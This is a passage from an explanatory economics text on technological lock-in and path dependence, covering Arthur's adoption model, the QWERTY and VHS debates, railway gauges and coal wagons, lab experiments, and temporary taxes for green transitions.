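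A larger subsidy for B can drive out A. When A leads by 60, a subsidy above 8 sends every buyer to B. If it lasts until B is more than 20 ahead, every new buyer will choose B even after the subsidy ends. A subsidy between 4 and 8 wins back only the buyers who lean towards B, which restarts the random walk between new barriers. With a subsidy of 6, those barriers lie at leads of 40 and 80 for A, and the walk eventually reaches one of them. No constant subsidy keeps both technologies in use permanently. Arthur thought governments faced this problem with road and rail freight, if the cost of each falls as it carries more. A government that tries to keep both viable by supporting the weaker one is on a "razor-edge", because small subsidies will not revive it and large ones will drive out its rival.

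*Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) reports similar results from later simulations, in which changing the strength of the network effects, even tenfold or more, was unlikely to undo a lock-in. Still larger changes could force a break-out, but the market then usually switched entirely to the other technology. Only a large enough market could return to a balance between the two. The example above may show why large changes can fail. If each earlier adopter adds only 0.01 instead of 0.1, the barrier moves from a lead of 20 to a lead of 200. A market in which A is 100 ahead is then no longer locked in, but one in which A is 1,000 ahead still is. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff argue that a break-out needs a third force besides the market and the technology, such as political decisions.

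The sharp barriers arise partly because the model has only two types of buyer. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, instead gave buyers preferences that vary continuously along a bell curve, and measured lock-in by the probability that the market would return to equal numbers of adopters. They concluded that lock-in does not occur unless increasing returns continue to stabilise it. Arthur had similarly argued that if learning stops improving a technology as it is used, both technologies may share the market.

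If buyers' preferences follow a bell curve, some buyer is always close to switching, so any subsidy has some effect. The market therefore meets Arthur's definition of flexible, even when the effect is negligible. Suppose buyers' preference for B over A averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2. When A leads by 40, a subsidy of 1 raises B's share of new buyers from about 2 per cent to about 7 per cent. When A leads by 100, the same subsidy raises it from about three in ten million to about three in a million.

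### The price of delay

In the market with two types of buyer, neither technology was better for everyone. Arthur used different payoffs, the same for every buyer, to show how a market can settle on the worse technology. The payoff is 10 + 0.1n for technology A and 4 + 0.3n for technology B, where n is the number of earlier adopters of that technology. B's payoff starts lower but rises three times as fast with each adopter, so if each technology had more than 30 earlier adopters, B's would be higher.

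B never gets that far, because the first buyer compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. That raises A's payoff to 10.1, and every later buyer has even more reason to choose A. A hundred buyers of A receive 1,495 in total, whereas a hundred buyers of B would have received 1,885. No buyer made a mistake, since each chose the better option available at the time.

The problem is that early buyers of B would have improved it for later buyers without sharing in the gain, which is an externality. A corrective subsidy based on current behaviour fails here, as it did in Sturm's empty industrial sector, and would even go to the wrong technology. When everyone chooses A, each buyer adds 0.1 to the payoff of every later buyer, so paying people for the benefit they actually bring to others would mean subsidising A.

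To move the market to B, a government would have to subsidize buyers. If it started at once, it would pay the first buyer of B 6 to make up the difference from A, the next buyer 5.7, and so on. After twenty adoptions, B yields 10 without a subsidy, the same as A, and the government can stop after a token payment to break the tie. The total is 63. If the government waits until 90 buyers have chosen A, A yields 19, the first buyer of B needs 15, and the payments must continue for fifty buyers, for a total of 382.5.

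| Buyers of A before the subsidy begins | First payment | Buyers who need a payment | Total cost | Later buyers needed for B to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 | 63 | 61 |
| 30 | 9 | 30 | 139.5 | 91 |
| 60 | 12 | 40 | 246 | 121 |
| 90 | 15 | 50 | 382.5 | 151 |

Delay raises both the size of the payments and the number of buyers who need them, so the total cost grows faster than the delay. If the first payment is G, the total is G²/0.6 + G/2. The last column shows how many more buyers are needed for their total payoff from B to match what they would have got from A. It excludes the subsidy because that is a transfer. If only 100 buyers remain after the 90th adoption of A, staying with A is better, even though B would have been better at the start.

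Stopping early is also costly. Suppose the government begins at once but runs out of money after fifteen buyers, having spent 58.5 of the necessary 63. B now yields 8.5 and A still yields 10, so the sixteenth buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after that. The shortfall of 4.5 ends the adoption of B, whereas under diminishing returns a subsidy that fell slightly short would have done only slightly less good.

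### What Arthur thought governments could do

Arthur advised that under diminishing returns it is usually best to let the superior technology, or the best mix of technologies, emerge through buyers' choices. Under increasing returns, the best technology is not guaranteed to survive, and a government that clearly favours one outcome should tilt the market towards it at the outset. Timing is then "all-important", because events influence the outcome only at certain times.

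This advice is hard to follow when nobody knows how good each technology will become. At first, a regulator sees that A's payoff is 10 and B's is 4. To prefer B, the regulator must know what its payoff will be after dozens of people have adopted it. Puffert notes that lock-in may come before anyone knows the payoffs of the different paths. A subsidy is therefore cheapest when the government has least reason to be confident that it is backing the right technology.

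Arthur considered two ways to explore more technologies before the market settles. Early adopters could receive limited rights to compensation from later users, somewhat like patents. Latecomers could easily get round rights that covered only a narrow design, while rights to a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, would discourage others from exploring it. Alternatively, the government could pay for adoption of promising but less popular technologies. Arthur cited the dispute over solar energy subsidies as a sign that the eventual returns of such technologies are hard to judge, and added that exploring many unknown paths has obvious costs.

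In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that real markets often make avoidable errors of this kind. That question is separate from how lock-in works, because a subsidy can be too small to shift a market to another technology whether or not the shift would be worthwhile.

### Why users stay when they could change

In Arthur's model, each buyer chooses only once, so lock-in works entirely through new buyers. Many real users do replace their equipment, and they often buy the same kind again. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traced these repeat purchases to three conditions, using the example of the standard QWERTY typewriter keyboard.

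The first is technical interrelatedness, the need for the parts of a system to fit together. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its layout, and a typist's skill was worth more if offices had machines to match. The second is economies of scale across the whole system. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, more typists learned that layout, which lowered the cost of using it for everyone. The third is quasi-irreversible investment. A typist who had learned one layout could learn another only at considerable cost. (Physical damage can be irreversible in a stricter sense, since no amount of money may restore what is lost.)

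David argued that by the 1890s new designs let manufacturers change a machine's layout cheaply, while retraining typists was becoming more expensive. Rival manufacturers therefore adopted QWERTY to suit the typists. A subsidy for machines with another layout would have gone to manufacturers, who could already switch at little cost. Changing the standard would also have required someone to pay for retraining, and few employers had a reason to do so, because a trained typist could take the skill to another firm.

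Railways show how the conditions work together. Puffert points out that durable equipment can hold a technology in place only until the equipment wears out. None of the track or rolling stock built to the standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches in the early nineteenth century is still in use, yet more than half of the world's routes still use that gauge. Wheels must fit the track, and railways almost never replace both at once, so each replacement follows the old gauge. Even a company that could replace everything would lose through traffic unless its neighbours converted too. A tax on the standard gauge would have to outweigh these costs for a company converting alone, or else lead many companies to convert together.

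### Increasing returns without path dependence

These explanations all involve increasing returns, but *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) showed that neither increasing returns nor path dependence implies the other. Path dependence here has the broad sense that long-run outcomes depend on history. Page's examples use urns of coloured balls. In each period someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds others according to a rule. Returns are increasing if drawing a colour makes that colour more likely next time.

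One urn begins with a maroon ball and two brown ones. Drawing maroon adds a ball of each colour, while drawing brown adds a batch of brown balls that grows larger every period. Either colour becomes more likely after someone draws it, so both have increasing returns. But brown always comes to dominate the urn, whatever the early draws are.

Another urn has balls of four colours. Drawing a red ball adds a maroon one, and drawing a maroon ball adds a red one. Green and brown are paired in the same way. No colour has increasing returns, since drawing it makes it less likely to be drawn next time. But every draw of red or maroon raises the pair's combined share, so the pair's long-run share depends on the early draws. This dependence arises because the two colours reinforce each other, as separate institutions in a society may do.

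The early car industry shows why the distinction matters. Arthur suggested that petrol gained its decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead, and that a properly developed steam car might have been preferable. Page agrees that petrol, steam and electric cars all had increasing returns, but thinks petrol's were much larger. Most Americans lived in the countryside, and a driver could carry petrol in a can but not electricity. Page writes that if history ran again a million times, petrol would probably win almost every time. A small subsidy for steam in 1896 might therefore have changed the outcome if Arthur is right, but would probably have failed even that early if Page is.

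Arthur's example of the slow starter has increasing returns without path dependence. All buyers are alike, so the order in which they arrive makes no difference and A always wins. A small subsidy would not change the outcome, even on the first day. A technology whose success owed nothing to accident may therefore still be hard to dislodge, and a small early intervention may not have been enough to stop a technology with increasing returns.

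Page also argues that path dependence often comes from negative externalities, where one choice gets in the way of another. Easy profits from oil, for example, weaken a country's incentive to develop other industries. Positive externalities alone need not make history matter if a single decision-maker can reconsider rejected projects together. Suppose three projects each lose 5 on their own, but every pair of them creates an extra benefit of 6. Two projects together lose 4, but all three together gain 3. A decision-maker who has turned down the first two can approve all three when the last one comes along. Three separate investors would never begin, because each would compare a loss of 5 with doing nothing. Arthur's buyers are like these investors because they choose one at a time and nobody combines their choices.

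## Whether markets really lock in inferior technologies

In many real markets, unlike in Arthur's model, a company owns the technology and has good reason to coordinate its buyers. Liebowitz and Margolis base their case against costly lock-in on this difference. They accept that history often decides which technology wins, but they doubt that it leaves people with an inferior technology when somebody knew of a better one worth the cost of adopting.

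### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis sort path dependence into three degrees by how much harm an early choice does and whether anyone could have avoided it. They illustrate the degrees with the contest between two home video recorder formats, JVC's VHS and Sony's Beta, which VHS won.

| Degree | Definition | What would make VHS an example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects but does no harm | The formats were equally good, and chance picked VHS |
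| Second | The choice proves regrettable, but nobody could have known at the time | Beta turned out better only after VHS had won |
| Third | The choice is worse than an alternative that people knew about and could feasibly have reached | Most buyers preferred Beta, but none knew that the others did too |

On this view, only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, because only then could someone have done better with the knowledge available. This follows the economist Oliver Williamson's test of remediability, under which a critic of the market has to name a feasible arrangement whose benefits exceed all its costs, including those of organising everyone and administering the policy. If switching would benefit users by 100 but cost 120 to arrange, keeping the existing technology is efficient.

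### How an owner can steer buyers to the better technology

In Arthur's example of a slow starter, a government had to spend 63 on the first twenty buyers of technology B before B could compete with A. A company that owned B could spend the same 63 by selling below cost, then earn it back from later buyers. The 22nd buyer gets 10.3 from B and would get 10 from A, so the company can charge that buyer up to 0.3 above cost. By the hundredth buyer, it can charge up to 23.7 above cost. Ignoring interest, the company recovers its 63 by the 41st buyer and is 885 ahead by the hundredth.

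Liebowitz and Margolis make the argument with landowners at two sites, where each firm that settles makes the site more valuable to the next. A landowner can offer early arrivals cheap leases and collect higher rents from later ones. They calculate that, with a hundred firms to attract, the owner of site A could profitably spend up to 1,450 and the owner of site B up to 2,090. The second figure seems to be a slip, since it is the sum of the gains of 110 firms. The sum for a hundred is 1,750, which still lets the owner of B outbid the owner of A.

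This mechanism fails if the better technology has no owner. Nobody owns a railway gauge, so a company that paid others to adopt a better one could not charge the railways that joined later. The mechanism can also fail when the technology is patented, because the patent may expire before the owner recovers its early losses, or rivals may find a way round it.

The owner must also foresee that B will become the better technology. If nobody does, nobody will risk the 63, and Liebowitz and Margolis would class the result as second-degree. An error is avoidable only if someone knows enough to choose B while most buyers do not, and that person fails to profit from the knowledge. Liebowitz and Margolis call these conditions very restrictive. Puffert replies that imperfect foresight is normal for new products in untested markets and was present in most of the cases that believers in path dependence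 cite.

Full knowledge would not always solve the problem either. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that if payoffs depend on the final number of users and everyone knows the payoffs, everyone choosing B is an equilibrium. But if buyers choose at the same time, everyone choosing A is also an equilibrium, because when a hundred buyers choose A, each gets about 20, while a buyer who chose B alone would get about 4.

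Many of the people who would gain from B may not be in the market yet. David (2000, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*) observes that today's users cannot coordinate with people who do not yet exist. If a technology has an owner, the owner can act on their behalf because it expects to charge them later. If it has no owner, only the state or a charity is left to do so. David adds that a bad choice may persist for a different reason than the one that caused it. The initial obstacle may be the absence of future users, and the obstacle decades later may be the cost of getting existing users to move together.

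### Does "remediable" define the problem away?

David's main objection is that the avoidable errors Liebowitz and Margolis demand will be rare by definition. If everyone knew they would gain from a switch, even after all the costs of arranging it, rational people would already have switched. Like Arthur, David uses "lock-in" to mean a stable equilibrium that may be good or bad.

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, calls the sceptics' reasoning circular. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard than QWERTY. David answers that she is assuming markets correct their own failures, which is the point in dispute. He also sees no basis in theory for the sceptics' presumption that the actual outcome is close to the best one until somebody proves otherwise.

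The charge is only partly fair. An insurer would keep much of the gain from retraining its typists, at least until they left, so its failure to do so is some evidence that retraining is not worth much now. But this is not evidence about whether typists in the 1890s could have settled on a better layout before anyone had to retrain.

Having to pay for a remedy can also be a loss, even when the remedy is worth its cost. David's example is the computer code that had to be repaired before the year 2000, which he estimated cost $300 billion. Programmers could have chosen other date formats cheaply at the beginning. Liebowitz and Margolis do count past errors, but only if someone knew at the time that the alternative was better. David also complains that they ignore Williamson's distinction between remedies that people can arrange privately and those that need public authority. A government may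 be able to undo a lock-in even when no company could do so profitably.

Organizations and Markets' *Paul David on Path Dependence* (2007) defends the remediability test by asking, if nobody could have foreseen an inefficiency and nobody can now correct it at a net gain, "then what of it?" Puffert considers the test useful for judging government policy but much less useful for explaining how economies develop. It is the right test for an authority considering a tax on an established technology, since past losses cannot be recovered. It gives poor guidance when technologies are first being adopted, because nobody can yet prove what an alternative is worth.

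### The typewriter keyboard

David's 1985 article made QWERTY the standard example of an inferior technology that won the market. By his account, its early lead was small, with little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Some rival makers soon offered an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. But the first touch-typing instructors taught on QWERTY, and the rival makers adopted it.

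The claim that QWERTY is much worse for typists rests largely on a 1944 US Navy experiment with a layout that August Dvorak had designed in the 1930s. *The Dvorak Keyboard* recounts that fourteen typists needed an average of 52 hours of training to match their QWERTY speeds, and ended up 74 per cent faster. David repeated the claim that retraining paid for itself within ten days. But Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, note that Dvorak himself conducted the study as a naval officer and stood to earn licence fees from his patent. In 1956 the General Services Administration, which manages US government supplies, published a controlled test of twenty typists. Those using Dvorak's layout were less accurate, and the lead researcher advised against adopting it.

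*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. The ergonomic studies it cites give Dvorak an advantage of at most 2 to 6 per cent. For *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, West (1998) had eight experienced typists type common pairs of letters on both keyboards and found Dvorak 4.0 per cent faster. Differences in skill cannot explain this result, because each person used both layouts, but the sample was small and real work involves more than pairs of letters. Puffert cites a higher estimate, about 10 per cent, from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman.

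Suppose retraining takes the Navy's 52 hours and the typist does no useful work in that time. With a 4 per cent gain in speed, the typist recovers those hours after about 1,350 hours of typing. A 2 per cent gain takes about 2,650 hours, and a 10 per cent gain about 570. A few heavy typists might find this worthwhile. Beginners have nothing to unlearn, so for them a small loss from QWERTY could persist in every generation. Yet computer users can now change their layout in software, and QWERTY still dominates. This suggests that most people who know of the alternatives think the gain is too small to bother with.

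Galbraith and Kay go further and argue that QWERTY was close to the best design for the first machines, whose metal type bars jammed when neighbouring bars rose in quick succession. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, they count 146 letter pairs that would have used neighbouring bars with QWERTY, against 2,358 with Dvorak. They infer that the inventors kept the design principle a trade secret, partly because their letters hardly mention the layout. That omission is weak evidence of secrecy. Koichi and Motoko Yasuoka, whose research is described in Smithsonian Magazine, instead trace the layout to the needs of telegraph operators transcribing Morse code.

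Even if there was a good reason to adopt QWERTY in the 1870s, that reason does not explain why the layout survives on machines without type bars. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis also did not answer David's explanation that typing schools gave QWERTY its lead. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but did not show that any had. QWERTY may well owe its dominance to that early lead, but the best measurements suggest that it slows typing by only a few per cent.

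Dvorak's layout also had an owner, whereas QWERTY had passed into the public domain, so the ownership mechanism should have favoured Dvorak. The layout's failure fits the view that it offered little improvement, but it may also mean that its inventor could not afford to retrain a country's typists.

### Video recorders

The contest between Beta and VHS is better evidence for the sceptics. Sony launched its Betamax recorder in April 1975 with one-hour cassettes. VHS reached American shops in the summer of 1977, in machines from the electronics company RCA that could record for four hours. Within months VHS was outselling Beta in the United States, and by mid-1979 it led by more than two to one. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

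Arthur had cautiously suggested that the market might have chosen the worse video format in VHS. Liebowitz and Margolis found little support for this. VHS and Beta were technically very similar, and in four reviews *Consumer Reports* preferred the VHS picture twice, preferred the Beta picture once and found no difference once. The VHS cassette was larger and held more tape, so it could record for longer at any given quality, and VHS won despite Beta's two-year head start.

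Puffert accepts that this refutes the claim that the inferior format won, but still sees path dependence in the contest. A 1992 history by Michael Cusumano and colleagues found that manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so. Later, video shops stocked more films for the format with more users, which drove Beta out of the market. Each format had an owner trying to create this momentum, much as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict.

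### Railway gauges

Railway gauges had no such owners. The engineer George Stephenson took the standard gauge from the mining tramway where he had gained his early experience and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. A rival team for that contract had proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert reports that many engineers today would prefer a gauge wider than Stephenson's but do not think the gain would justify conversion.

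The mixture of gauges has been much more wasteful. North America had six in widespread use by the 1870s, and Australia and Argentina each still had three regional standards when Puffert wrote. Spain's separate gauge became more costly as its trade with the rest of Europe grew, but the estimated $5 billion cost of conversion hindered change. Puffert blames the mixture mainly on early builders, who planned local lines and did not foresee a continental network. By Liebowitz and Margolis's definition, that makes it second-degree path dependence. Its cost is still large and lasting, so the label is a poor guide to how much a lock-in matters.

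### Britain's coal wagons

The small wagons that carried Britain's coal until the mid-twentieth century are the strongest example of an avoidable error. Many belonged to the collieries rather than the railways that hauled them. In 1915 Thorstein Veblen mocked them as "silly little bobtailed carriages". Puffert reports that the historian Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent.

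The railways could not capture most of this return. Regulation required them either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. They would also have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the fleet. A subsidy equal to the benefit of one more large wagon would therefore have been small at the start, as in Sturm's empty industrial sector. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries following the Second World War.

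Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the wagons as a cheap way to deliver small amounts of coal without expensive road haulage. Scott found that few customers benefited from small deliveries, and argued that Van Vleck had underestimated the savings by assuming that ownership and regulation would stay the same. Puffert does not call the case third-degree, because Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the institutions. Even so, the case shows that property rules can keep an inferior technology in use when a private switch would be unprofitable.

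### Laboratory markets

Experiments can rerun a market with a different technology in the lead, which historians cannot do. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had volunteers choose repeatedly between two competing platforms. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), the players never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty contests, even when it had a substantial head start. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of lock-in lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) uses this conclusion to defend the QWERTY keyboard.

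Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 students in Norway and then changed one payoff. Each market had four players of two types, like two buyers and two sellers. A player earned more when more players of the other type, and fewer of their own, chose the same platform. In one version, each player earned 9 a round if all four used the better platform and 7 if all used the worse one. Only one platform was open for the first five rounds, and players could choose between the two for the next ten.

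The change raised the earnings of a player who was the only one of their type on the worse platform while both players of the other type were there, like a lone seller facing two buyers. In the version above, these earnings rose from 8 to 19. The change affected neither the equilibria in which everyone shares a platform nor any player's best response to the others, so standard theory gave no reason to expect it to matter. The table shows the average share of players who chose the better platform in the last ten rounds of each session.

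| Platform open at first | Original payoffs | Changed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Worse one, dearer to join | 93% | 24% |
| Worse one, cheaper to join | 98% | 33% |
| Better one, cheaper to join | 99% | 51% |

Coordination collapsed whether or not the better platform was risk-dominant. Heggedal and Helland think players simply repeated choices that had paid well before. With the changed payoff, a head start for the worse platform also lowered the chance that a player chose the better one by about 11 percentage points. But these markets rarely settled on either platform, so they did not lock in to the worse one. In the last set, players changed platform 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent with the original payoffs.

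The experiments show that people can fail to coordinate on the better option even when it is plainly better. They are weaker evidence about QWERTY or railways, because players could change platform every round by paying only the new platform's access fee, without having to retrain or relay track. *The Qwerty Phenomenon* adds that earlier studies rejected lock-in because they left out status quo bias, people's tendency to prefer what they already have. It attributes part of the resistance to switching to users' habits, which a four-person game lasting little more than an hour may not reproduce.

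### Lock-ins that a joint decision undid

Sweden drove on the left until 3 September 1967, when the whole country changed to the right. About 83 per cent of voters had opposed the change in a 1955 referendum, but parliament approved it in 1963. As on Arthur's island, small payments to individual drivers would have been useless, so the government set a date, prepared new signs and junctions, and kept most traffic off the roads during the changeover.

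Railways in the American South made a similar change without a government order. Most of them used a gauge of 5 feet, which cut them off from the lines to the north. Early in 1886 the companies agreed to convert together. On 31 May and 1 June, crews moved one rail three inches inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to the standard one for trains to run through. Puffert attributes the rapid spread of a common gauge across North America to growing long-distance trade, the formation of large railway systems and cooperation between independent companies.

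In both changes, people already knew which standard to adopt, because Sweden's land neighbours drove on the right and the northern railways used the narrower gauge. Much of the equipment was also easy to adapt. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, and Southern crews could drive new spikes and adjust some rolling stock before the changeover. Narrowing a track is cheaper than widening it, since the sleepers and bridges are already wide enough.

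A parliament or a group of companies could also bind nearly everyone whose choice mattered. Once the change was complete, nobody had to pay people to maintain it, because drivers who went back to the left or railways that went back to a 5-foot gauge would have harmed themselves. Typists were harder to organise because they were numerous, worked for many employers and could not relearn a keyboard overnight. Britain's coal wagons had fewer owners than there were typists, but the owners' legal rights made it expensive to make them change until the state bought them out.

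### Which technologies the evidence covers

There is strong evidence that early events can fix a standard for generations, especially for railway gauges. Markets may also keep people on a much worse technology when a better one is known and affordable, but the evidence for this is weak for products like video recorders, where the companies that own the technology can invest in winning users. It is stronger for standards that nobody owns and for systems whose costs and benefits are divided among many owners. However, the coal wagons are the only case here with a large measured loss that a feasible reform might have avoided.

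Pest control in farming is another candidate. Puffert describes research by Cowan and Gunby on farmers who could control pests with predatory insects instead of chemicals. Pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields kills the predators, so the method works only if all the farms in an area adopt it. Persuading them all is often too expensive, and nobody owns the method in a way that would let them charge every farm that benefits. However, new pests and resistance to pesticides have sometimes ended the lock-in to chemicals.

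The evidence is weakest where a losing technology never had the chance to develop. Cowan argued that the light-water nuclear reactor spread because Cold War governments rushed a submarine design into civilian use, and that other designs might have become better with the same investment. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that nobody can know what engineers would have learned from designs they did not pursue, so the claim can be neither proved nor disproved. Researchers can time typists on two keyboards, but they cannot compare today's reactors with designs that never received decades of development. A loss of that kind could therefore be large without ever appearing among the proven cases.

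## Temporary and conditional taxes that move an economy between equilibria

A tax can move an economy out of a bad equilibrium if the authority does not tie the rate to the damage it measures in that equilibrium, as with the standing tax in the assurance game. Economists have developed two versions of this idea. One raises a tax or subsidy above the Pigouvian rate for a limited time and then lowers it. The other is a permanent rule that sets the rate according to what people do, including in states the economy has never been in.

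A big push is a large, temporary intervention meant to move an economy to another equilibrium. In 1943 the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued for one in eastern and south-eastern Europe. A shoe factory built on its own might fail because its workers would spend little of their wages on shoes, but many factories built at the same time could succeed because their workers would buy one another's products.

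### A tax of 31 per cent, then 20

In *Green transitions*, a paper on climate policy, van der Ploeg and Venables (2025) model households that choose between a clean good, such as an electric car, and a dirty one, such as a petrol car. As more people buy the clean good, others develop a taste for it. In the main example, the clean good costs 1.1 to make and the dirty one costs 1. Each dirty unit does damage worth 0.2, however many people buy it, so the Pigouvian tax is 20 per cent.

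Households divide their purchases so that

X/Y = (aX/aY) × (pY/pX)⁴,

where X and Y are the quantities of the clean and dirty goods, pX and pY are their prices, and aX/aY measures how much people like the clean good relative to the dirty one. This relative taste is 1/3 while the clean good has less than 40 per cent of sales. Between 40 and 60 per cent it climbs to 3 as people copy one another, and then it stays there.

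The dirty equilibrium survives until the clean share reaches 40 per cent and copying begins. At that share X/Y is 2/3, so the price term has to equal 2, which means that the dirty good must cost 1.19 times as much as the clean one. Its price must therefore reach 1.31, and that takes a tax of 31 per cent. The formula gives these clean shares:

| Tax on the dirty good | Clean share, starting from the dirty equilibrium | Clean share, starting from the clean equilibrium |
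|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 67% |
| 20% | 32% | 81% |
| 30% | 39% | 85% |
| 31% | 86% | 86% |

The first 30 points of tax raise the clean share by 20 points, and the next point raises it by 47. After the switch, the government can return the tax to 20 per cent, which is also the best rate in the clean equilibrium. Even abolishing the tax would not restore the dirty equilibrium; the government would have to subsidise the dirty good by about 8 per cent. This is hysteresis, where undoing a shift takes a larger change than the one that caused it.

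A temporary subsidy can also move the economy out of the dirty equilibrium. If the government keeps the tax at 20 per cent and subsidises the clean good by 9 per cent, the dirty equilibrium disappears, and the government can end the subsidy once everyone has adjusted.

The regulator in Mallory's river example saw no damage in the bad equilibrium because the brewery had closed. The car regulator measures the damage correctly in both equilibria but still leaves the economy in the worse one. Copying keeps it there, and van der Ploeg and Venables assume that copying redirects spending without directly making anyone better or worse off. The Pigouvian formula therefore gives no reason to subsidise the clean good.

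Copying amplifies the effect of a small tax, so a government can achieve a modest cut in emissions with a lower rate than it would otherwise need, but copying also raises the rate needed to switch equilibria. Both effects also occur if the clean good gets cheaper as firms learn to make it. Van der Ploeg and Venables cite a rule of thumb that each doubling in the use of wind turbines, solar panels or batteries cuts unit costs by 20 to 40 per cent.

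All this depends on strong copying. In the example, relative taste rises ninefold as the clean share goes from 40 to 60 per cent. If it rose less than 2.25-fold, each tax rate would have only one equilibrium, and the ordinary Pigouvian tax would be enough. Researchers have found that households in Las Vegas and Britain copy their neighbours' solar panels, but the effect may not be large enough to create more than one equilibrium. Van der Ploeg and Venables concede that there is little or no evidence of complementarities strong enough for small interventions to have outsized effects.

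### Transitions that stall

Cars last for years, so a tax changes the fleet slowly. In a second version of the model, a fixed fraction of cars wears out each period, and buyers look only at current prices and the current fleet. The number of clean cars can then rise for a while but stall once people buy only enough to replace the ones they scrap. In this version copying sets in more gradually, and a 10 per cent tax on the dirty good is enough to prevent the stall.

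A transition can also fail because the government ends the higher tax too soon. Suppose a tenth of the cars in the earlier example wear out each year and new buyers divide according to the formula. Under a 20 per cent tax, the tipping point is a clean share of 44 per cent. The share returns to 32 per cent if it is below that point and rises to 81 per cent if it is above. The higher tax must therefore last until the clean share passes 44 per cent.

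| Temporary tax | Years until the clean share passes 44% |
|---|---|
| 31% | 61 |
| 40% | 12 |
| 50% | 8 |

A tax of 31 per cent is barely enough, because for decades barely 40 per cent of new buyers choose a clean car. If a government set the tax at 40 per cent and removed it after ten years, the clean share would have reached 42 per cent, but all of the gain would eventually disappear. Arthur's slow-starting technology failed in the same way when its subsidy ended after fifteen buyers.

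When buyers look ahead, the outcome also depends on their expectations. Van der Ploeg and Venables adapt Krugman's model of history and expectations to this case. As in Krugman's model, expectations can decide the outcome only if the starting point, here the clean share, lies in a middle range.

A government could use generous subsidies to persuade the households that can switch most cheaply to do so, raising the clean share into the middle range. It would then have to convince everyone else that the transition would happen. If they believed it, their own choices could in theory complete the change without a mandate. The model does not explain how a government could earn that belief.

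### When nobody knows the tipping point

In the car example, the government knows that 31 per cent is enough. Van der Ploeg and Venables also consider a government that must guess. It has one chance to choose a subsidy for the clean good, s, on a scale where 1 means no subsidy. The expected payoff is

V(s) = F(s) × ΔU − c(s − 1)²,

where F(s) is the probability that s is enough to cause the switch, ΔU is the value of the switch and the last term is the cost of distorting the market in the meantime. The level needed is 1.5 on average. The best subsidy is 1.55 when the government is fairly sure of that level and 1.6 when it is less sure. With still more uncertainty, it drops to 1.2.

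These three figures fit a case in which the switch is worth 1, c is 2 and the level needed follows a bell curve around 1.5:

| Standard deviation of the level needed | Best subsidy | Chance of a switch | Cost | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.55 | 98% | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 84% | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 16% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A subsidy of 1.5 has an even chance of working. When uncertainty about the tipping point is small, a slightly larger subsidy raises that chance considerably, so the extra spending is worthwhile. When the uncertainty is large, a subsidy of 1.6 has only a 63 per cent chance of working and costs 0.72, more than its expected benefit. The government then does better to spend a little, even though a small subsidy will work only if the tipping point is low.

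The best subsidy drops suddenly because the government's expected payoff has two local maxima, one at a large subsidy and one at a small subsidy, and as uncertainty grows the payoff at the large subsidy falls below the payoff at the small one. The sudden drop depends on the shape of the distribution. If every level in a range were equally likely, the best subsidy would fall steadily as uncertainty grew. A government may care more about making the switch than about the expected payoff. In the most uncertain case in the table, it would need a subsidy of 1.75, at a cost of 1.13, to have an 80 per cent chance of success.

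Van der Ploeg and Venables therefore see an advantage in regulating quantities. In the car example, copying begins when clean cars reach 40 per cent of sales, whatever the tax. The tax needed to reach that share depends on how readily buyers substitute one good for the other, which the exponent in the formula represents. If the exponent were 3 instead of 4, the dirty equilibrium would persist until the tax reached 39 per cent, and if it were 5, until 26 per cent. A government that required a minimum share of clean sales would not need to know the exponent, but it would still need to know where copying begins, and it would not know in advance how much the requirement would cost buyers.

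### Charging for current harm in every state

With a permanent rule, the planner might not need to find a tipping point. Sandholm's rule, which in the assurance game charged each firm for the harm it was currently doing, requires the planner to know how people's choices affect one another but not what each person prefers. The rule originated in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, Sandholm's study of road pricing, in which the planner puts a charge on each route and lets drivers choose, without asking about their preferences.

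Traffic is an easy case because, with congestion, total payoffs usually have only one local maximum. In *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, Sandholm (2004) proves that if total payoffs satisfy a concavity condition, efficient behaviour is stable from any starting point. Positive externalities tend to violate this condition, and the planner then has to rely on people's occasional mistakes to reach the efficient outcome.

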